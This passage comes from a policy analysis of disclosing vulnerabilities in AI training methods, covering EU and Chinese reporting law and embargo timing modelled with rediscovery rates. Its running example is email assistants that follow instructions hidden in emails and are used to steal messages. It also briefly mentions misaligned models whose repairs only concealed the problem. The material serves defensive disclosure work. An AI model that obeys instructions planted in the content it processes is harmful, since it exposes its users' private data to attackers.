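Reports go through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer makes its cybersecurity decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, so a flaw in a product sold throughout the EU could be reported to 27 national teams before there is a fix. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where appropriate, all users.

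The national team that first receives the report may delay sharing it with other national teams in exceptional circumstances, for example when the flaw is under coordinated disclosure. A separate EU regulation sets the conditions for a delay, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A delay does not excuse the manufacturer from reporting.

Under the law, anyone may also voluntarily report any vulnerability in a product to a national team or ENISA, and doing so does not in itself increase their liability. Under a separate directive, NIS2, the national teams also help finders contact affected companies and manage flaws that several companies share. They could do for European companies much of what CERT/CC does.

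### Methods, downloaded models and hosted models

The email recipe is almost certainly not a product under the European Union law, which defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that this generally means machine code or source code. A recipe described in a paper is neither. A training script released with the paper would be source code, but the draft does not treat sharing free, open-source code in a public repository as placing it on the market.

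Training software that a company sells for customers to install is a product, but an attacker exploits the email flaw in the finished assistant, which may no longer contain any of that software. The law probably does not cover a developer's private training system either. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, says that internal systems such as those used to build and test software do not count as part of the product. The law will therefore usually apply to a flaw in a training method only through a model or an application.

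Downloadable models are harder to classify. A file of weights contains numbers that another program uses to calculate outputs, so it fits neither meaning of computer code well. But developers often release weights together with code that runs them, and a desktop application that contains a model is clearly software. A regulator could also treat the weights and the program as one product. The draft guidance treats a printer and its drivers this way, even though customers download the drivers separately.

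The law covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, but this can include a free model or other free software that draws users to a platform where the company sells other services. Open-source software gets lighter treatment if its source code is openly shared and its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, so an open-weight model with a restrictive licence may not qualify.

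Companies that build on someone else's model have duties of their own. *AI in every product*, a briefing by another law firm, CMS, argues that any company that puts an AI model in a product and sells it under its own name is a manufacturer. This follows closely from the legal definition, provided that the result counts as a product. CMS also considers fine-tuning a strong sign of "substantial modification", which can make the company that did it a manufacturer. That seems too broad as a general rule, because the legal test is whether the change affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose, and some fine-tuning does neither.

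A hosted model that customers reach only through a website is generally not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) exclude standalone software offered as an online service. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial summary of the final guidance, explains that whether software counts as a product depends on where it runs. Remote processing is an exception if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the remote software or had it designed.

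Suppose A offers its assistant through a website and also through a phone app that sends each email to the same hosted model. The law would not cover the website alone, but the app is a product and the model is part of it. A's duty to report could then depend on how customers reach the model, even though the flaw is the same. If the app used another company's hosted model, the app would still be a product, but the model would probably not be part of it.

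The Commission has not yet explained how these rules fit with the EU's AI Act. Its guidance isn't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether a file of weights is software.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act has its own reporting duty for companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are broadly the most capable models, and the law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The duty can apply to companies outside Europe. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that publishing a model on a site such as Hugging Face, where people in the EU can download it, is enough to bring it under the Act.

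Article 55, as adopted in 2024, requires these companies to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A July 2026 regulation, cited in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), amended the Act to simplify its implementation, so companies should check the 2024 wording against the current text.

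The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines for the first report. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
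| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A flaw that has caused no incident does not trigger these reports. But signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks and must update it if they have reason to think their safety case no longer holds, so the office could still learn of the flaw that way. A training flaw that let anyone switch off a model's refusal to help with biological weapons might require such an update before any harm occurred. The email recipe probably would not, since the code mainly concerns much larger dangers than leaked messages.

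### China's two-day report

China's *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products* took effect on 1 September 2021 and apply to companies in China that provide network products, both hardware and software. A provider that discovers or is told of a vulnerability in its product must immediately verify it and assess the possible harm. It must report the vulnerability within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report covers the product's name, model and version, along with the vulnerability's technical characteristics, possible harm and reach.

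The ministry's platform passes the information to China's national computer emergency team and to a national centre for cybersecurity alerts. If an upstream component contains the flaw, the provider must also warn that component's supplier. It must tell users, including downstream companies, if they need to install an update.

Early reports help the Chinese authorities protect organisations that use the product. They could also give the state time to exploit the same flaw elsewhere before anyone fixes it. EU governments could use reports under the Cyber Resilience Act in a similar way, but the Act requires a flaw to be reported only once an attacker is already using it.

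Other provisions bar finders from publishing a vulnerability before the provider has a remedy, unless they consult the provider and report to the authorities, who then assess the case. Finders also must not publish tools made for exploiting flaws, or give undisclosed vulnerability information to organisations or individuals abroad, except the provider of the product. This last ban prohibits "providing" the information, which suggests that it covers private sharing, and a cautious finder would assume that it does. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the ban is in a list of conditions on publishing vulnerabilities.

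The ministry may expect companies to report more than the rules require. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging library, to the foundation that maintains it. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Alibaba did not make Log4j, and the rules only encourage those who find flaws in other organizations' products to report them to the government. A Chinese company that learns of a flaw in another organization's AI model might well report it to the ministry to be safe.

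China's 2021 rules don't mention AI models, weights or training methods. An installed assistant is software and probably counts as a network product, but whether a file of weights counts is as unclear as it is in the EU. A company that hosts an assistant may instead count as a network operator. Operators have to verify and repair flaws in their own systems promptly, but the article on operators doesn't require a report within two days. The rules also don't define when a model's bad behaviour is a vulnerability, so it is uncertain whether a side effect such as emergent misalignment would count.

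### One training flaw reported in three countries

Suppose company A is American, B is French and D is Chinese, and each sells an email assistant that customers install on their computers. A finder in Britain has confirmed that all three assistants follow instructions hidden in emails, and has seen no sign that anyone has exploited this. On a Monday morning, the finder sends each company an explanation of the flaw, a test email that demonstrates it and a request to keep it secret for 90 days.

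The United States has no general law requiring A to report an unexploited flaw to the government, although A's contracts might. A could choose to inform the government, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before their December 2026 announcement. If A's assistant is on sale in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act also applies to A, but the finder's message does not require A to report the flaw. If A has a Chinese business that supplies the assistant, that business may have to file the two-day report.

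B has no duty to report under the Cyber Resilience Act at this stage either, but it may have one under French law. A military planning law passed in 2023 requires software publishers to notify ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, of significant vulnerabilities in products they supply in France, whether or not anyone has exploited them. B would have to judge whether the flaw is significant, and so would A if it supplies its assistant in France. Their lawyers would also need to work out how this duty fits with the newer EU reporting rules.

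D may have to report to the Chinese ministry by Wednesday. The finder's request for secrecy doesn't suspend that duty, so the ministry could learn of the flaw 88 days before the planned publication. D's report would be about its own assistant, but the technical explanation would apply equally to A's and B's assistants, which would still have no fix. If the finder's message named A and B, D might pass on their names too.

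It is also unclear how freely D may work with the other two companies. The exception for providers should allow a Chinese finder to tell A about a flaw in A's assistant, but D's test results are about D's own assistant, which A does not provide. D could argue that the three assistants share one flaw and that each company is therefore a provider of an affected product. The rules do not address flaws shared by products that have no component in common. Sending the results to CERT/CC or to the recipe's foreign authors would be riskier, because neither provides any of the assistants.

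The finder's legal risk depends partly on location. The Chinese rules cover people who discover vulnerabilities, but the text is unclear on whether this includes people outside China. A finder in Britain who never travels to China may face little risk in practice. One who lives in Shanghai or works for a Chinese company could probably warn A and B about their own products, but should get legal advice before sending a copy to CERT/CC.

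Suppose that on day 20 a criminal uses a hidden instruction to steal messages from one of B's customers. Once B learns of this, it has 24 hours to send an early warning through the EU platform. A's duty is less certain. If regulators treat the flaw in the two assistants as one vulnerability, A's product also contains an exploited vulnerability, and A must report it after hearing of the attack. If they treat it as two, A has to report only after an attack on its own assistant. The CVE rules would normally give A and B separate IDs because a safe version of the recipe exists, but the duty to report under EU law doesn't depend on how many IDs a flaw has.

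The AI Act would probably add no reporting duty in this case. The three companies fine-tuned models for a narrow task, so they are unlikely to be providers of models with systemic risk, and a theft of emails may not count as a serious incident.

The finder could tell A and B first, give them time to add filters, and tell D later. This would reduce the risk of an early leak to any government, but D's customers would be exposed for longer, and D could fairly complain that the finder had withheld a warning because of where D is based.

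## How long to withhold details: rediscovery and retraining

The British finder in the last example asked A, B and D for 90 days of secrecy, a common period for software flaws. A sensible period for a flawed training method depends on how soon the companies that know of the flaw can protect their customers, and how soon somebody else will discover it. If the companies act first, the delay has kept the flaw from attackers, but also from people who could have protected themselves, such as a customer who would have turned off automatic forwarding the same day.

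### A rate of rediscovery

Suppose that other people are equally likely to find a secret flaw in any given week. Write r for the rate per year. Over a very short time Δt, the chance of rediscovery is r × Δt, so the chance that the flaw stays secret is 1 − r × Δt. Multiplying these chances together for all the short periods in t years gives e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Therefore

chance of rediscovery within t years = 1 − e^(−rt)

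With r = 0.06 per year, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw is about 1.5% within three months and 4.4% within nine. With r = 1, it is about 22% and 53%. At the lower rate, a finder can wait with little risk while developers retrain their models, but at the higher rate somebody else is more likely than not to find the flaw within nine months.

### Two estimates from 2017

In two studies, researchers tried to measure rediscovery in ordinary software, partly to inform a debate over whether the US government should report the flaws it finds or keep them for spying.

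Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had rare access to the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile, or an r of about 0.06. The figure was 0.87% in a typical 90-day period and about 40% over the full 14 years.

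The same records also support a higher rate. Ablon and Bogart used a model with a constant rate of discovery to estimate an average life of 6.9 years for the 127 exploits with suitable dates. That rate is 1/6.9, or about 0.145 a year, more than twice the first figure. The two rates probably differ partly because the first is a median and its total includes flaws whose status was uncertain.

Both figures come from one group of skilled researchers, who may look for flaws that other people miss. Ablon and Bogart could also count only the rediscoveries that somebody made public. If a second attacker found a flaw and kept quiet, the records would still show it as secret.

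Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used suppliers' own records instead. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The share was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL. An earlier version of the study estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. The researchers lowered the estimate after finding that some Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

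This study is closer to an embargo because it measures time from when the supplier first receives a report. But it counts only reported discoveries. Attackers don't report what they find, and other people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. Suppliers' records can also be incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

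Most of the repeat reports came in the first month. Other people had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month and 10.2% within a year, whereas a constant rate would have produced about 58% within a year. Some of the difference arises because counting stopped once a flaw was patched. The rest may arise because a few flaws are easy to find and most are hard. If so, a flaw still secret after two months is likely to stay secret for longer, and the risk of rediscovery is greatest in the first weeks, when developers have had the least time to act.

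### Duplicate reports in 2026

Many people can now use AI tools to search the same code at once. Jeremy Stanley, the maintainer Coopersmith quoted as tempted to give up on embargoes, coordinates flaw reports for several large open-source projects. Those projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, and Stanley described their processes as "bursting at the seams". Lang (2026), from Red Hat's cryptography team, added that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the first report was still under embargo.

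Linux kernel developers saw the same thing. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, wrote that there had been about one duplicate a day during the previous week. Tarreau had also asked a language model running on a local computer to search the kernel's networking code for one class of bug. Without any hint, the model found a flaw that somebody else had recently published.

Linux kernel developers used to ask finders to report flaws privately unless they were already public or trivial to discover. The new version of *Security bugs*, in the kernel's documentation, requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public. In the developers' experience, several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The finder should still withhold the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) and give it to maintainers privately if they ask.

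Joshua Peisach objected to the change because publication draws attention to a bug that few people may know about. Tarreau replied that if one language model can find a bug, another probably will, and that criminals might already have been using such bugs for weeks or months. His point about rediscovery is persuasive for tools that anyone can run, but his point about criminals is a guess.

The cost of finding a flaw also matters, because an expensive search is harder for other people to reproduce. In the discussion that Coopersmith joined, Greg Dahlman distinguished between a flaw found with a small model on a desktop computer and one that cost a company tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. He also pointed out that dropping an embargo does not give maintainers more time to write fixes, and can slow them down by interrupting other work.

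Coopersmith said the kernel developers and the makers of three domain-name servers seemed to share Stanley's view. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, argued that secrecy can delay a patch, because maintainers have to spend time protecting the information. If so, an embargo on an easily found flaw could leave users exposed longer without keeping any attacker from finding it.

A wider group gave similar accounts of duplicate reports at the CVE Program's forum in July. Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said that organisations may find a flaw internally and then receive an outside report of it months later. That gap is long enough to matter for training flaws. But another speaker, Ben Edwards, who had looked for signs of AI's effect in publication data, cautioned against relying on anecdotes.

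### From reports to a rate

The maintainers' accounts show that duplicates have become a practical problem, but they do not give a reliable rate. The closest figure comes from Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba. In the thread that Coopersmith quoted, Bagnall estimated that people had reported "maybe a third" of valid Samba security bugs more than once. The table converts his estimate and the 2017 measurements into constant rates that would give the same results in three months. For Samba, it assumes that all the duplicates arrived within three months of the first report.

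| Evidence | Found again within three months | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, private exploits (measured) | 0.87% | 0.035 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome (measured) | 9.5% | 0.4 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android (measured) | 20.2% | 0.9 |
| Samba, 2026 (a maintainer's estimate) | about 33% | 1.6 |

A rate of 1 is therefore plausible for some software, and the Android figure was close to it nine years ago. But not every second finder is an attacker. Of the flaws made public in the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 that people had found with AI. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of these, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. That figure includes only attacks that somebody noticed. For about 23% of all exploited flaws, the first confirmed attack came on or before the day of disclosure.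 The median time from disclosure to the first attack fell from 120 days to 80, which leaves users less time to install a fix.

None of these figures covers training methods. An AI tool can read a published recipe as easily as code, but confirming a flaw in the recipe may require training several models, which costs more than running a program. Rediscovery should therefore be slower for a flaw like subliminal learning than for the invented email recipe, which anyone can test with one message. A second team found the flaw in token probabilities within months, and several teams found Spectre, but these cases are little help in estimating how soon other flaws will be rediscovered, because rediscovery is part of what made them well known.

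### Who is protected in time

Every number in the following example is an assumption. A finder privately tells developers whose models account for 60% of the use of all affected models. They need nine months to retrain. Customers never replace 30% of the old models, measured by use, because they run downloaded copies or ignore updates. Write c for the share reached, u for the share never replaced and T for the retraining time in years. On average, the share of use protected before anyone else finds the flaw is

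c × (1 − u) × e^(−rT)

The table starts from these assumptions and then changes one at a time.

| Assumptions | r = 0.06 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% reached, nine months, 30% never replaced | 40% | 20% |
| 90% reached | 60% | 30% |
| Retraining takes three months | 41% | 33% |
| 60% never replaced | 23% | 11% |

At the low rate, faster retraining adds only one percentage point, so the finder would do better to look for more affected developers. At the high rate, it adds 13 points, which is more than the gain from reaching another 30% of use. If customers keep their old models, the result is poor at either rate.

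An embargo should also do better than publishing at once. Set aside the models that nobody replaces, and suppose that every developer needs nine months from the day it learns of the flaw. Immediate publication informs attackers and developers together, so every customer is exposed for nine months. With r = 1 and a nine-month embargo, customers of the developers who were told are exposed for an average of

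T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r ≈ 0.22 years

or 2.7 months, assuming that whoever rediscovers the flaw uses it. Customers of the other developers face the same 2.7 months, followed by nine more after publication. The embargo reduces average exposure only if the developers who were told account for more than about 30% of use. With r = 0.06, the threshold is only about 2%.

These thresholds are low because customers in the example have no quick way to protect themselves. A customer who can turn off forwarding on the day of publication is exposed for those 2.7 months under an embargo, but not at all under immediate publication. A finder should therefore consider what customers could do with a warning as well as how long developers need. An embargo only postpones the danger for customers who will never replace their model, while a warning might persuade them to stop using that model.

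### Filters, fine-tuning and retraining from scratch

The nine-month figure in the example does not come from a survey of developers. Actual disclosures give better evidence of how long quick mitigations take than of how long retraining takes. Ninety days was roughly enough for OpenAI to block the ChatGPT extraction prompt and for providers to restrict their interfaces, but some systems in the study of memorised books were still vulnerable after that.

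Fine-tuning can be quick, but repairs to misaligned models have sometimes only hidden the problem, so testing may take much longer than the training. A developer who announces a repair after two weeks may not yet know whether it works on unusual questions.

The open-source debate gives only a rough indication of how long retraining from scratch takes. Stanley worried that AI companies train on their users' prompts, so a maintainer who used a chatbot to write a fix might reveal the flaw to the chatbot's other users. Dahlman replied, according to the thread Coopersmith quoted, that the mailing list's 14-day embargo was far shorter than the time needed to train a large general-purpose model, and that even 90 days was probably too short for such leaks to be the main concern. This is one person's judgement, but it supports assuming that retraining takes months. A developer might also wait to use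 the corrected method in its next planned model, in which case the delay would depend on its release schedule.

One deadline cannot suit all three responses, because they take different amounts of time. Suppose a filter takes two weeks, fine-tuning and testing take six weeks, and retraining takes nine months. With r = 1, the chances of rediscovery in those periods are about 4%, 11% and 53%. A 90-day embargo would keep customers uninformed for 11 weeks after the filter was ready, but would end six months before the retrained model was ready.

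If a filter works well, the finder can base the disclosure deadline on the time needed to deploy it, and retraining can continue after disclosure. Waiting for retraining makes sense only if no quicker measure gives much protection and the flaw is hard to rediscover. At a rediscovery rate of r = 0.06 per year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw during nine months of secrecy is only 4.4%, which may be acceptable if the flaw could do grave harm. At r = 1, someone else would probably find it in that time.

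Another option is to start counting the embargo when the fix is ready. Linux kernel developers count their seven-day limit from that point, according to their documentation, and allow a delay only for testing and coordinating large releases. This way, developers don't have to predict how long the fix will take. But a developer who never finishes could keep the flaw secret indefinitely, so a finder would also need a final date for publication.

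### Releasing details in stages

A finder can publish in stages. A first notice can warn people that a type of system is unsafe, a second can describe mitigations, and a third can give the full explanation, with tests that let other people check their models. The kernel's rule for AI-found bugs is a simple version of this, because the bug is public from the start but the reproducer stays private. Tarreau argued that withholding working attacks slows unskilled attackers, who cause the most damage.

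Withholding details gives less protection against anyone with a good AI model. In the discussion that Coopersmith joined, Bagnall warned that language models make it easier to create an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. ROCA's two-stage release gave little protection even before such tools were common.

Suppose the finder in the nine-month example issues a public warning after one month. With r = 1, the chance of rediscovery before the warning is only 8%, so customers of the developers who were not told spend much less time in danger without knowing it. But the warning shows other people where to look. If it triples the rate of rediscovery for the remaining eight months, the chance that someone finds the flaw before the retrained models are ready rises from 53% to 88%. The finder should therefore issue the warning only with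 a mitigation that will still work after attackers understand the flaw.

For the email recipe, the first notice could tell companies to make their assistants ask the user before forwarding anything. This would protect against many possible attacks, so recommending it would reveal less about the flaw than advising companies to keep instructions separate. It would also still be useful once the details were public. Users would have to answer more questions, and some would probably approve requests without reading them.

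The mitigation notice can be more specific once the main developers have filters in place. The finder should publish full details when more secrecy would protect few additional people. That point may come before every model is retrained, especially if the models still affected are downloaded copies whose owners have ignored earlier warnings. The finder can still withhold a ready-made attack from the public and give it privately to developers who need to test a repair.

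### Leaks and other omissions

The calculation ignores leaks, which become more likely as more companies learn of the flaw. If 20 companies each have a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the annual rate at which the secret is lost rises by 0.4. With r = 0.06, the chance of losing it within nine months rises from 4.4% to 29%. Telling more developers is therefore less attractive than the earlier table suggests, though CERT/CC's record suggests that 2% may be too high for ordinary cases. Developers can also reveal a flaw by working visibly on a fix, as happened with Linux and Meltdown.

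In the example, every rediscovery counts as a loss, but the second finder may be another researcher who reports the flaw responsibly. A duplicate report can be useful, because the developer learns from it that the flaw is easier to find than expected. In the discussion Coopersmith joined, Bachmeyer suggested treating duplicates as a signal to end the embargo and move faster. A finder and the developers could agree at the outset to issue the public warning earlier if a second independent report arrives.

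Secrecy also prevents research that could shorten the repair time or show that a repair has failed. The Linux kernel documentation recommends handling most bugs in public, partly because a small closed group can test less and is more likely to miss valid uses of the software. The formula treats T as fixed, but publishing some of the details might reduce it.

Finally, the calculation includes only models that already exist. If one new developer adopts the flawed recipe every month, nine more developers will train with it during a nine-month embargo. A warning that named the recipe could spare them a retraining run, even if it didn't explain how to exploit the flaw.
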